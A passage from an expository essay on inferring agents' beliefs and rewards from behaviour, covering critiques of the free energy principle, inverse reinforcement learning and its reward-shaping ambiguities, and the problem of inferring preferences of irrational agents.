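In the same passage, Friston and colleagues ask whether the Bayesian description of a system's behaviour also describes what happens inside it. They answer that this "is a question that cannot be answered", because internal states are inaccessible by construction. That reason holds only for an observer limited to what crosses the system's boundary, and they go on to mention brain imaging and invasive procedures as ways of looking past it. Such evidence isn't behaviour, so on their account behaviour alone leaves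 the question open.

### Is the principle empty?

In *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019), Samuel Gershman asks what the principle does and does not predict. He finds the question hard to answer because each application has its own generative model, approximations and account of the neurons. When a prediction fails, a defender can replace any of these and keep the principle.

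Friston and his co-authors largely concede that the free energy principle has no empirical content on its own. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), they call it "(almost) tautological" and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which can be used to simulate the flight of a particular ball but not to work out how to throw one. They add that the free energy principle may still be falsifiable where its postulates refer to a specific class of phenomena.

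*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) disputes the comparison with the principle of least action. When physicists apply that principle, they claim that real systems follow paths that minimize an action, which an experiment could refute. Noether's theorem is a closer match. It links symmetries to conservation laws, so that energy is conserved, for example, when the laws governing a system stay the same over time. An experiment could show that a system lacks the symmetry, but it could not refute the link. This seems the better analogy, and it implies that the free energy principle is respectable mathematics from which we can learn very little about any particular animal.

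A related charge is that people who use the principle confuse the map with the territory by treating features of their equations as features of the brain. *On the map-territory fallacy fallacy* (2022), by Ramstead and colleagues, rejects this charge. It is legitimate to model a system as if it made inferences, but the model shows what an agent believes only if its probabilities are the agent's own, and calling it a map doesn't establish that.

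Much of this dispute comes from treating three kinds of claim as one. Da Costa and colleagues separate the principle from the *process theory*, a hypothesis about how brains carry out the calculations. A model fitted to one person's choices is a third kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A system with a Markov blanket behaves as if it inferred what lies outside | An error in the proof; data can only show that a system doesn't meet the assumptions |
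| Process theory | Firing rates encode the probabilities of hidden states, and dopamine encodes precision | Recordings in which they vary in some other way |
| Fitted model | This person's choices follow from these preferences, this precision and this picture of the task | Poor predictions of new choices, or better ones from a rival model |

Data can provide evidence about whether the principle applies to a given system. Friston and colleagues suggest in *Path integrals* that one could check two of its assumptions, the smoothness of random fluctuations and the pattern of influences across the boundary, by comparing statistical models of the system's behaviour over time. Failing the check would mean that the principle does not describe that system, but would not show that the principle is false.

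The process theory is easier to test. Da Costa and colleagues equate the average membrane potential of a group of neurons with a quantity in their equations, and the group's firing rate with a probability. They report that simulations based on this reproduce patterns of brain activity such as the weaker response to a repeated stimulus. This is some evidence for the theory, but the patterns were already known, and other theories may produce them too. According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), some researchers still think the predictions of active inference differ too little from those of other theories to be falsifiable.

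Gottwald and Braun also show that in the most popular version of the process theory, perception and action effectively minimize different free energies, even though the theory is appealing partly because they are supposed to minimize the same one. The designers impose this separation, which doesn't follow from the mathematics of inference. A recording that matched the equations for perception would therefore be weak evidence for the equations for action.

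### A network whose constants are priors

The theorem guarantees at most that some generative model exists, so Isomura and colleagues looked for one for a specific class of neural networks. Their networks have two layers, and neural activity and connection strengths both change to reduce a single cost function. Connections grow stronger between neurons that are active together, and a delayed signal adjusts this learning according to how badly past decisions turned out.

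They prove that the cost in such a network has the same form as variational free energy for an agent in a partly hidden environment with binary states, observations and decisions. The proof matches the network's constants to the agent's priors, so one can read the priors off the network. Unlike the thermostat, the network can have false beliefs, because its priors can differ from the true frequencies in the environment, which biases its decisions.

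Simulations of networks that learn to find their way through mazes support the result, but they illustrate the equivalence more than they test it, because it follows from the assumptions. The claim that living neurons meet those assumptions, especially the shared cost function and the delayed signal, could turn out to be false. An experimenter could estimate a real network's priors from its early activity and then predict how its connections will change. This would test far more than whether some prior exists, because the estimates would be fixed before the change took place.

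### Tests on people's choices

*The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compares active inference with rival models of human choice. Twenty-five people made 120 rounds of choices about where to look for apples in a forest, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. One path always gave 6 apples, and the other gave between 0 and 12. The second path averaged 9.6 apples in a good context and 2.4 in a bad one, and the context changed at random. In some rounds participants could first give a ranger one apple to learn the context.

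The researchers fitted three models to each person's choices and compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, which favors a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Active inference scored better than two basic reinforcement learning models, which learn from rewards, one with a model of the environment and one without. They take the participants' strong preference for asking the ranger as a sign that the active inference model captures a taste for exploration.

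That preference is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who knows the averages and cares only about apples, not about information for its own sake, would also ask the ranger. Without the ranger, she can expect 6 apples per round. With the ranger, she takes the risky path in the good context and the safe path in the bad one, so she can expect (9.6 + 6) ÷ 2 − 1 = 6.8.

The model comparison also gives active inference an advantage. The active inference model has five free parameters, including separate weights for reward, for learning about the current context and for learning about the payoffs. Zhang and colleagues list no weight for information among the rival models' parameters, so the result may show only that a model with such a weight does better than models without one. A comparison with a reinforcement learner that has an exploration bonus would be more telling. The theory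 also gives the three terms equal weight, whereas the fitted model estimates their weights from the data, so a good fit doesn't confirm the formula for expected free energy in particular.

The brain recordings have a similar limitation. When participants chose a path, activity in part of the middle frontal gyrus correlated strongly with both expected free energy and its reward component. A region that tracks only the expected number of apples could produce both correlations.

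Zhang and colleagues count it as a strength of the approach that, by the complete class theorem, some set of priors always describes a person's behaviour. They too omit the theorem's condition that the behaviour be admissible. If the priors could be chosen freely, a good fit would not be evidence for the model. Their good fit is some evidence because they let only five parameters vary, so the model could have failed. It did fail to reproduce one pattern, which is that late in the experiment participants still occasionally chose the risky path in the bad context. The researchers suggest that participants may have forgotten the payoffs and wanted to check them again.

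Poschl uses only simulated agents to test whether an observer can tell versions of active inference apart by the choices they produce. The agents choose between two options whose payoffs switch either often or rarely, and they may ask for a hint that is right 85 per cent of the time. He compares three versions, which differ in how an agent adjusts its precision or its habits. He generates choices from each version, fits all three to those choices and checks whether the version that produced them also predicts them best. He reports that this procedure can recover the version with separate settings for each context.

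## Recovering a reward function from behaviour over time

Researchers who study linked decisions usually avoid the problem of inferring beliefs by assuming that the agent knows the effects of its actions. Under this assumption, which economists call *rational expectations*, the agent believes the true transition law, and an observer can estimate that law by recording what follows each action. If the observer also knows the discount factor, only the reward function remains unknown. Computer scientists call inferring it *inverse reinforcement learning*, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds a good policy by trial and error.

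Engineers took up the problem because they can often watch an expert, such as a helicopter pilot, but have no formula for flying well. They could train a program to copy the pilot's actions, but a program with a reward function could also work out what to do in conditions the pilot never met. However, many reward functions fit the pilot's actions, and some of them lead to bad decisions when conditions change.

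### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, asked which reward functions make a given policy the best one. Let π(s) be the action the agent takes in situation s, and let V(s) be the discounted total it can expect from s onwards if it keeps following π. The policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays. For every situation s and action a,

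r(s, π(s)) + β Σ p(s′|s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′).

V is a weighted sum of rewards, and the weights depend only on π, p and β. The observer knows all three, so each inequality is linear in the unknown rewards. Ng and Russell often let the reward depend only on the situation, and then r(s, π(s)) and r(s, a) cancel.

A rat is in a box with two chambers. Each chamber has a lever marked "stay", which keeps the rat where it is, and a lever marked "switch", which moves it to the other chamber. The discount factor is 0.9. The rat always presses "switch" in chamber 1 and "stay" in chamber 2. If its reward depends only on the chamber it is in when it presses, all the inequalities reduce to the condition that the reward in chamber 2 is at least as large as the reward in chamber 1.

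A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the inequalities. V is then zero in every situation, so both sides of each inequality are zero and every policy is optimal, including the rat's. Any other constant reward also makes the two sides equal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, warn that a program that only has to satisfy the inequalities may return such a reward. A constant reward gives the rat no reason to prefer its behaviour to any other. Requiring strict inequalities rules out constant rewards but still allows every pair of numbers in which chamber 2 has the larger one.

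The inequalities also depend on what the observer assumes about the agent's beliefs. Suppose a rat prefers chamber 2 but mistakes each lever for the other. It will press "stay" in chamber 1 and "switch" in chamber 2, and an observer who assumes that it knows what the levers do will conclude that it prefers chamber 1.

### Choices that vary

People and animals rarely do the same thing every time they are in what looks like the same situation, and a policy that always takes the best action cannot account for this. Economists dealt with the difficulty first. Daniel McFadden's model of single choices, from the 1970s, supposes that the agent knows something the observer doesn't: each action carries a private bonus or penalty, a *shock*, that changes from one occasion to the next. John Rust extended the model to sequences of choices in 1987. If the shocks are independent and follow what statisticians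 call a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)) ÷ Σ exp(Q(s, a′)),

a formula that computer scientists call *softmax*. Q(s, a) is again the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows, but the value of a situation is now V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)). This is a little more than the largest Q, because a favourable shock will sometimes make another action better. The formula takes the spread of the shocks as the unit of reward. An observer who doesn't know that spread faces the same trade-off as between preferences and precision in active inference.

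Taking logarithms gives

ln π(a|s) − ln π(a′|s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller based an estimation method on this step in 1993. The choice probabilities reveal how much better one action is than another in the same situation, counting everything that follows. But they don't reveal Q itself, or how much of the difference comes from the immediate reward.

Suppose the rat receives a reward of 1 per step in chamber 2 and nothing in chamber 1. Solving the equations shows that V is exactly 1 higher in chamber 2, so the lever that takes the rat there or keeps it there is better by 0.9. The rat presses "switch" about 71 per cent of the time in chamber 1 and "stay" equally often in chamber 2. However long the observer watches, they can recover only the difference in value between the two levers in each chamber, which is 0.9 in both cases.

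Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced the same kind of formula to machine learning in 2008, but derived it differently. In the later form of their approach, the agent receives a bonus for being unpredictable, equal to the entropy of its choice probabilities, and has no private shocks. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model is equivalent to the one with private shocks once their units match. For each action, the two models give the same Q and the same probability, so nobody can tell from a record of situations and actions whether the agent has private shocks or a preference for unpredictability. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy, and mention a third interpretation, in which entropy measures the cost of learning about the options.

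### Five missing numbers

The gap between unknowns and data widens as the number of situations grows. With five situations and two actions, there are 51 unknowns (10 rewards, 40 free transition probabilities and the discount factor) but only five free choice probabilities.

Rational expectations and a known discount factor remove 41 of the unknowns, but 10 rewards still face five choice probabilities. The five missing numbers have a simple form. Choose any number h(s) for each situation and define a new reward function:

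r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′|s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

This change in effect subtracts h(s) from the reward when the agent leaves situation s and adds the discounted h of the next situation. Along a path through s₀, s₁ and s₂, the first step adds βh(s₁) − h(s₀) to the discounted total on average, and the second adds β²h(s₂) − βh(s₁), so βh(s₁) cancels. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −h(s₀). The discounted total of every policy therefore changes by the same amount, which depends only on where the agent starts, so the best policy stays the best.

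The same holds for softmax choices. Q(s, a) falls by h(s) for every action a, so the differences between actions stay the same, and so do the choice probabilities. Computer scientists call the change from r to r′ *potential-based reward shaping*, after a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues. In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in econometric terms that this is essentially the only ambiguity under the softmax model. With the same transition law and discount factor, two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities only if some h turns one into the other.

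If h(s) is the agent's own V(s), then r′(s, a) equals ln π(a|s), the logarithm of the choice probability. For the rat, this is −0.34 for the lever it usually presses and −1.24 for the other. Under this reward both chambers have value zero, so the rat has no reason to look ahead. A rat that plans to reach chamber 2 behaves exactly like one that simply likes pressing "switch" in chamber 1 and "stay" in chamber 2. The reward ln π(a|s) also fits the record for any discount factor, so without some restriction on rewards an observer can't tell how patient the rat is either.

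### When the levers change

As long as the box stays the same, it may not matter which of these rewards the observer picks. To see what happens when it changes, let h be 0 in chamber 1 and 10 in chamber 2. The shaped reward is then:

| Chamber and lever | True reward r | Shaped reward r′ |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber 1, "stay" | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Chamber 1, "switch" | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
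| Chamber 2, "stay" | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Chamber 2, "switch" | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9 |

An agent that always takes the best action chooses "switch" in chamber 1 and "stay" in chamber 2 under both the true reward and r′. With the true reward, "switch" is worth 9 and "stay" 8.1 in chamber 1, while "stay" is worth 10 and "switch" 9.1 in chamber 2. With r′, the values in chamber 1 are unchanged, and in chamber 2 "stay" is worth 0 and "switch" −0.9. The better lever is worth 0.9 more than the other in both chambers under both rewards.

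Now suppose someone crosses the wires, so that "stay" moves the rat and "switch" keeps it where it is. Once the rat has learned this, it presses "stay" in chamber 1 to reach chamber 2, then keeps pressing "switch" to remain there, collecting a reward of 1 per step. By contrast, an agent that maximizes r′ remains in chamber 1 and keeps pressing "switch", which earns 9 per step under r′, a discounted total of 90, but a true reward of 0. If it starts in chamber 2, it leaves at the first opportunity.

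The observer's mistake was to attach the 9 to pressing "switch" in chamber 1, when the benefit came from where the lever used to lead. If the observer had attached it to moving from chamber 1 to chamber 2, the shaped reward would have remained valid after the rewiring, because the terms in h would then depend on where the rat actually goes. The original record fits both versions because, in the original box, the rat made that move exactly when it pressed that lever.

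### Assuming that one reward is known

Methods that return a single reward function need more than behavioural data. Econometricians usually assume they know the reward for one action, the *anchor action*, in every situation. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, for example, the anchor action is replacing the engine, and the model includes the replacement cost.

The anchor supplies exactly the numbers that are missing. Suppose the observer of the rat assumes that "stay" pays nothing in either chamber. Because ln π(stay|s) = Q(s, stay) − V(s), and pressing "stay" leaves the rat in the same chamber,

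V(s) = 0.9 V(s) − ln π(stay|s).

The rat presses "stay" 28.9 per cent of the time in chamber 1 and 71.1 per cent of the time in chamber 2, so V is 12.41 in chamber 1 and 3.41 in chamber 2. The reward for "switch" in chamber 1 must then be 12.41 + ln 0.711 − 0.9 × 3.41, which is 9. The same calculation gives −9 for "switch" in chamber 2.

The reward for "stay" in chamber 2 is really 1. The natural assumption that doing nothing earns no reward is therefore wrong here, and it makes the other inferred rewards wrong too. The result is r′, the reward function that fails when someone crosses the wires. No choice the rat makes in the original box could reveal the error.

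Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right about the original box, because any behaviour that follows the softmax formula fits some reward with the assumed anchor. Rawat and Rust are right about predictions for a changed box, because normalizing the reward of one action in every situation sets more than a zero and a unit. It also determines how much of each action's appeal is attributed to the action itself and how much to its consequences. Rawat and Rust mention a variant by van der Laan and colleagues (2026) that replaces the single action of known reward with a known way of mixing the actions that gives an average reward of zero in every situation. This variant works, and can fail, for the same reasons as the anchor.

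### Assuming that only the situation matters

Another remedy is to assume that the reward depends on the situation and not on the action. In the rat's box, a shaped reward can meet this condition only if h is the same in both chambers, so the choice probabilities now show that chamber 2 is worth exactly 1 more per step than chamber 1. According to Kang, this works in general if, under the transition law, only a constant h adds the same amount to all actions within each situation. It would fail if the levers did nothing, for example, because the rat's presses would then reveal nothing about the chambers.

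Unlike the anchor, this assumption can conflict with the record. It makes two differences depend on one number, and in this box the two must be equal. If the "switch" lever were stiff and the rat disliked pressing it, the differences would be unequal. But a rat that likes pressing "switch" in chamber 1 exactly as much as it likes pressing "stay" in chamber 2 would still produce equal differences and mislead the observer.

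Fu and colleagues built this restriction into a method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. It trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's actions from a program's, while the program learns to produce actions that the classifier labels as the expert's. The classifier's score is the sum of a reward for the situation and a shaping term. In one test, which Rawat and Rust recount, a simulated four-legged ant lost the use of two legs after training. An ant trained with an earlier adversarial method, which doesn't separate the two terms, could no longer move forward, but one using the reward from the new method learned to crawl.

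Kang shows that the classifier itself recovers at best ln π(a|s), which the observer could have estimated by counting choices. Separating this into reward and shaping requires further conditions: the true reward must depend only on the situation, each action's result must be certain, the situations must be sufficiently connected, and the training must reach an exact equilibrium. If any of these fails, the ambiguity can return. The ant's recovery is good evidence that the method can work in practice, but it provides little evidence about agents that also care how they act.

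### Margins, entropy and priors

Ng and Russell had proposed choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy outperform the next-best policy by as much as possible, within limits on the size of the rewards. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, this *maximum margin* rule assigns rewards of 0 and 1 to the rat's chambers. It would assign the same rewards if the true ones were 0.4 and 0.5, because a rat that always took the better lever would behave in the same way. The observer would then expect the rat to accept a one-off loss of reward of up to 9 to get from chamber 1 to chamber 2, when it would really accept no more than 0.9.

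Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, raise two objections to the rule. The first is that the observer must already have a good estimate of the best policy, which is hard to get if the agent seldom visits some situations. The second is that in some environments every action has an equally good alternative, so there is no margin to maximize. Noisy or careless behaviour is also a problem, because under the rule whatever the agent did counts as the best it could do.

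Ziebart's *maximum entropy* method describes behaviour by a list of features, such as the distance a driver covers and the number of turns. Many policies reproduce the observed averages of these features, and the method selects the most random of them. The result is a softmax policy whose reward is a weighted sum of the features. Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and it correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the paths left out of the fitting. Their original version also counted the randomness of the environment, which made the modelled agent too fond of risk when actions had uncertain results. They corrected this in 2010.

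The list of features, not the maximizing of entropy, resolves the ambiguity about rewards. If the list has a separate feature for every pair of situation and action, every shaped version of a reward fits equally well. If the list is short, the accuracy of the recovered reward depends on whether it includes everything the agent cares about. Suppose drivers avoid a bridge because of its toll, but the list contains only distance and turns. The method will attribute their detours to a dislike of turns, or to a weaker dislike of distance, and will predict the wrong routes when the toll ends.

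More data don't help distinguish between rewards that produce the same behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that with unlimited data the entropy method is equivalent to choosing the reward that makes the observed actions most probable. They also prove that the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded sequences. But they scale the error in each direction of the weight space by how strongly the fit responds to it, so a change of reward that leaves behaviour the same, as shaping does, counts as no error.

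Bayesian methods assign a probability to each possible reward function instead of picking one. In Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's method, the observer starts with a prior over reward functions and another over how consistently the agent takes the better action, and updates both on the observed choices. If r and r′ give every action the same probability, Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same factor after each observation. An observer who thinks them equally likely at the start will still think so after a million lever presses, and one who starts out nearly certain of r rather than r′ will remain so purely because of the prior.

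Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found an extreme form of this dependence when they tried an earlier Bayesian method by Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir. Its results were only slightly better than whatever reward function it started from. The maximum margin rule also contains a hidden prior. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that the rule chooses the reward a Bayesian would consider most probable if she expected most rewards to be close to zero.

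Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used their own method to compute policies that satisfied simulated agents' true preferences better than the agents' own imperfect policies did. Such an improvement doesn't require finding the right member of the family of shaped rewards, because in an unchanged environment the best policy for one member is the best policy for all of them.

### Rewards that change with time

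The ambiguity grows if the reward can change between steps. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for every sequence of rewards that produces a given softmax policy over a fixed number of steps. For any values assigned to each situation at each step, one can compute rewards that make those values correct. They choose the sequence with the fewest changes and prove that an algorithm can find it exactly and quickly. Alternatively, they look for rewards built from as few features as possible.

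The preference for few changes suits an agent whose task occasionally changes, such as a courier who finishes one delivery and begins another. If an agent's tastes instead drift a little every day, the method may report a few abrupt changes that never happened, even while fitting the behaviour perfectly.

### Reporting every reward that fits

A more cautious observer reports the *feasible set*, which contains all the reward functions consistent with the behaviour. Kim and colleagues extend this approach to agents who share a reward function but act imperfectly. For each agent, the observer sets an upper limit on how much the agent could be losing compared with the best policy, and each limit adds another linear constraint.

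Observing an imperfect agent as well as an optimal one can narrow down the possible rewards. Suppose the rewards of the two chambers are non-negative and add up to 1, and let x be the reward of chamber 2. From the rat that always chooses correctly, the observer learns only that x is at least 0.5. A second rat with the same rewards starts in chamber 1 and never leaves. By staying, it loses a discounted average of 0.9(2x − 1) per step. If the observer knows that this loss is at most 0.45, x cannot exceed 0.75, and the feasible set shrinks from [0.5, 1] to [0.5, 0.75].

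Kim and colleagues prove that adding agents never enlarges the set, and they identify when a new agent shrinks it. They also construct cases in which maximum entropy and ranking methods keep making a sizeable error, although their own set comes arbitrarily close to the rewards that make the best policy optimal. But these results depend on the declared losses. If chamber 2 is really worth 1, the second rat loses 0.9 per step, and a declared limit of 0.45 excludes the true reward. The observer may not notice the error, because the remaining set is not empty.

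### Watching in more than one environment

The most convincing way to separate the rewards is to observe the agent when its actions have different consequences. After someone crosses the wires, the rat with the true reward presses "stay" in chamber 1 about 71 per cent of the time, while a rat with reward r′ would almost never press it. In this box, the two records together rule out every shaped reward except those that add a constant to the true one.

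In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a general version for softmax agents. If an observer sees the policies of two agents who have the same reward function but face different transition laws or discount factors, any reward that fits both policies must be a shaped version of the true reward in each environment, perhaps with a different h in each. If the environments differ enough that this is possible only with a constant h, the two policies determine the reward function up to an added constant. Fitting both policies gives one equation for each pair of situation and action, but only two unknowns for each situation, so h usually has to be constant if the actions affect the transitions in sufficiently varied ways.

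The environments may also differ too little to identify the reward. Suppose the box has a third chamber, and the rewiring changes only which of chambers 1 and 2 a lever leads to. Let h be 0 in chambers 1 and 2 and 10 in chamber 3. The expected h after each press is the same before and after the change, so a reward shaped with this h fits both records. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the general condition that identification is impossible if shaping the reward with non-constant functions can give the same result in both environments.

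A reward function with this flaw can still be useful. In the three-chamber box, it also predicts correctly for any other rewiring that only exchanges chambers 1 and 2. Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied when a reward learned from several environments carries over to new ones. Rawat and Rust report the paper's finding that the reward can carry over without being fully identified if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent.

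A difference in patience can distinguish the true reward from r′, as a difference in the levers can. A second rat with the same true reward but a discount factor of 0.5 would press "switch" in chamber 1 about 62 per cent of the time, whereas with r′ it would do so 99 per cent of the time. The less an agent cares about the future, the more directly its choices show the immediate rewards. A deadline has the same effect. A rat that knows it is on the last step of the experiment has no reason to prefer either lever, because it receives the chamber's reward whichever it presses. With r′, it would press "switch" in chamber 1 more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

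Cao and colleagues assume the discount factors are known, but Yao and colleagues (2024), cited by Rawat and Rust, show that observing experts with different planning horizons can reveal both the rewards and the discount factors. If agents always take the best action instead of following the softmax formula, there are no shocks to set the unit of reward. Cao and colleagues cite a 2017 result showing that observing such agents in suitably chosen environments determines a reward that depends only on the situation, except for its zero point and unit.

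These results assume that the agent's tastes stay the same and that it knows about the change. Suppose someone crosses the wires, but the rat doesn't notice and goes on pressing as before. An observer who assumes rational expectations can still find a reward that fits both records perfectly, namely a taste for pressing "switch" in chamber 1 and "stay" in chamber 2. By the theorem, this reward is unique up to a constant. The observer has therefore mistaken a false belief for a preference, and adding the second environment makes that mistake look better supported.

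### Which errors matter

How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the reward. All shaped versions of a reward lead to the same policy in the original environment. They also predict the same response to a known bonus. If the rat gets an extra 0.5 for pressing "stay" in chamber 1, both r and r′ rise by 0.5 there, so they still differ only by shaping and still predict the same behaviour. Economists have used such facts to find predictions that hold whichever reward is correct. The shaped versions give different predictions when the transition law or the discount factor changes, and they assign different values to being in a particular chamber.

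The same distinction arises when an agent's payoffs depend on someone else's actions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) considers a ranger who chooses how to patrol and a poacher who responds to the patrols. In the following example, the ranger patrols either the north or the south of a park. A poacher's payoff in each area is the value of the animals there minus the cost of being caught times the chance of a patrol. In the south, the value is 4 and the cost is 2 for each of two poachers, but the poachers differ in the north.

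| | Poacher A | Poacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the north | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of being caught in the north | 10 | 2 |
| Goes north if the ranger patrols there 50% of the time | 88% | 88% |
| Goes north if the ranger patrols there 90% of the time | 6% | 60% |

A ranger who always divides the patrols equally can't tell the two poachers apart, however long the record. Each patrol schedule reveals only an average of the poacher's rewards, weighted by that schedule. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, observing the response to any single schedule doesn't provide enough information to choose a good schedule. Their ranger therefore varies the patrols, choosing each schedule partly for what the poacher's response will reveal. With their method, the loss from relying on the learned reward falls roughly as 1/√K after K rounds, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate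 in the hardest games. They measure success by how well the ranger's patrols work, so a mistake about the poacher's rewards counts only if it leads to a worse patrol.

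## When the observer does not know how rational the agent is

Every method for recovering rewards assumes that the agent always takes the best action, that it usually does, or that it falls short of the best by no more than a stated amount. But people forget, procrastinate and misjudge risks, so an observer who wants to know what they value must also work out how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether behaviour can reveal both. They divide the agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains any biases and mistakes the agent has. The observer knows the policy π perfectly and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

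"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves as its first theorem that, for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π. The proof takes one line, because a planner can return π whatever reward function it receives. Without an assumption about the planner, the policy therefore rules out no reward function.

The rat that always presses "switch" in chamber 1 and "stay" in chamber 2 fits all of these pairs:

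| Planner | Reward function | What would benefit the rat |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead and takes the best action | 1 per step in chamber 2, 0 in chamber 1 | Living in chamber 2 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each press the rat makes, 0 for any other press | Pressing as it does now |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each press the rat makes, 0 for any other press | Pressing the other levers |
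| Follows a fixed habit and ignores rewards | 0 everywhere | Nothing |
| Looks ahead and takes the worst action | −1 per step in chamber 2, 0 in chamber 1 | Living in chamber 1 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the habit and the two short-sighted planners *degenerate* because one half of each pair copies the policy and the other half does almost nothing.

Anyone who only wants to predict the rat can use any row of the table. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the paper, compares this to the theory that invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Physicists can ignore the difference between that theory and general relativity because both make the same predictions. But the difference between the rows matters to anyone trying to help the rat. A commenter gives the human example of a man who drinks coffee and has never tried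 heroin. He may want coffee, or he may prefer to drink less of it but be unable to wake up without it. One could even say that he really wants heroin, since he would enjoy it and seek more once he tried it, and that he is wrong to abstain.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to bound how badly an assistant might do if it knows nothing about the planner. The *regret* of a policy is how much less reward it collects than the best policy would. Whatever the assistant does, it can't rule out a regret of at least half the worst possible. Suppose it must serve someone tea or coffee, and each drink may be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. Always serving tea risks a regret of 2, the worst possible. Tossing a coin lowers the worst regret to 1 on average, and no other policy lowers it further. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2018), a machine learning conference, published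 with the paper, one referee found little new in this result and thought the argument about simplicity was the main contribution.

### Why more environments do not help

Crossing the wires in the rat's box distinguished the true reward from its shaped versions, but only because the observer assumed that the rat was maximizing its reward. A rat that minimizes a reward of −1 per step in chamber 2 goes to chamber 2 however the levers work, just like a rat that maximizes a reward of 1. Changing the sign of the reward reverses every comparison between actions, and changing from maximizing to minimizing reverses it back, so no environment can distinguish the two rats.

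A habit also still fits the behaviour if it includes a response to each wiring of the box. The short-sighted maximizer fits less well if its reward must stay the same, because it would keep pressing "switch" in chamber 1 after the levers had changed. If the wiring counts as part of the situation, the maximizer still fits, because its reward can depend on the wiring too.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

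When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They show that preferring simpler pairs does not favour the true pair.

The shortest program that produces a planner and reward function fitting the policy can be turned into a program for the policy by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. Building each degenerate pair from the policy takes only a little more code. The habit's planner returns the policy and ignores everything else, and the short-sighted maximizer's reward function returns 1 if the policy would take the action and 0 if it wouldn't. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest pair that fits. The negative of the true reward function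 also belongs to a pair that fits the policy. Its planner reverses the sign of the reward function it is given and then applies the true planner, so this pair is about the same length as the true one.

The true pair is probably much longer than the degenerate ones, as Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A complete policy records what each person would pay after seeing each number. The true pair must also specify how much of each offer reflects the number and how much reflects the person's taste, and why the number mattered more for chocolate than for wine. People disagree about such divisions. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a study of choices between gambles, some participants changed their minds about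 which answer was rational after hearing an argument.

The weakest point is the fixed number of bits. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann don't calculate the number, and the same NeurIPS referee complained that it might be large. It also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair takes pages of code. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to languages in which a few basic operations, such as finding a maximum or changing a sign, are short. That seems fair, because the designer of the peculiar language would need to know the true pair already. The argument removes the reason for expecting a preference for simplicity to lead to the right reward function,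 though it doesn't prove that the preference leads to the wrong one.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. A penalty on running time would not rule out a habit, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs but would admit mixtures of them, such as an agent that follows a habit in half of all situations and maximizes a tailored reward in the rest.

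Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply them. People judge one another's goals and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

### Charity towards the agent

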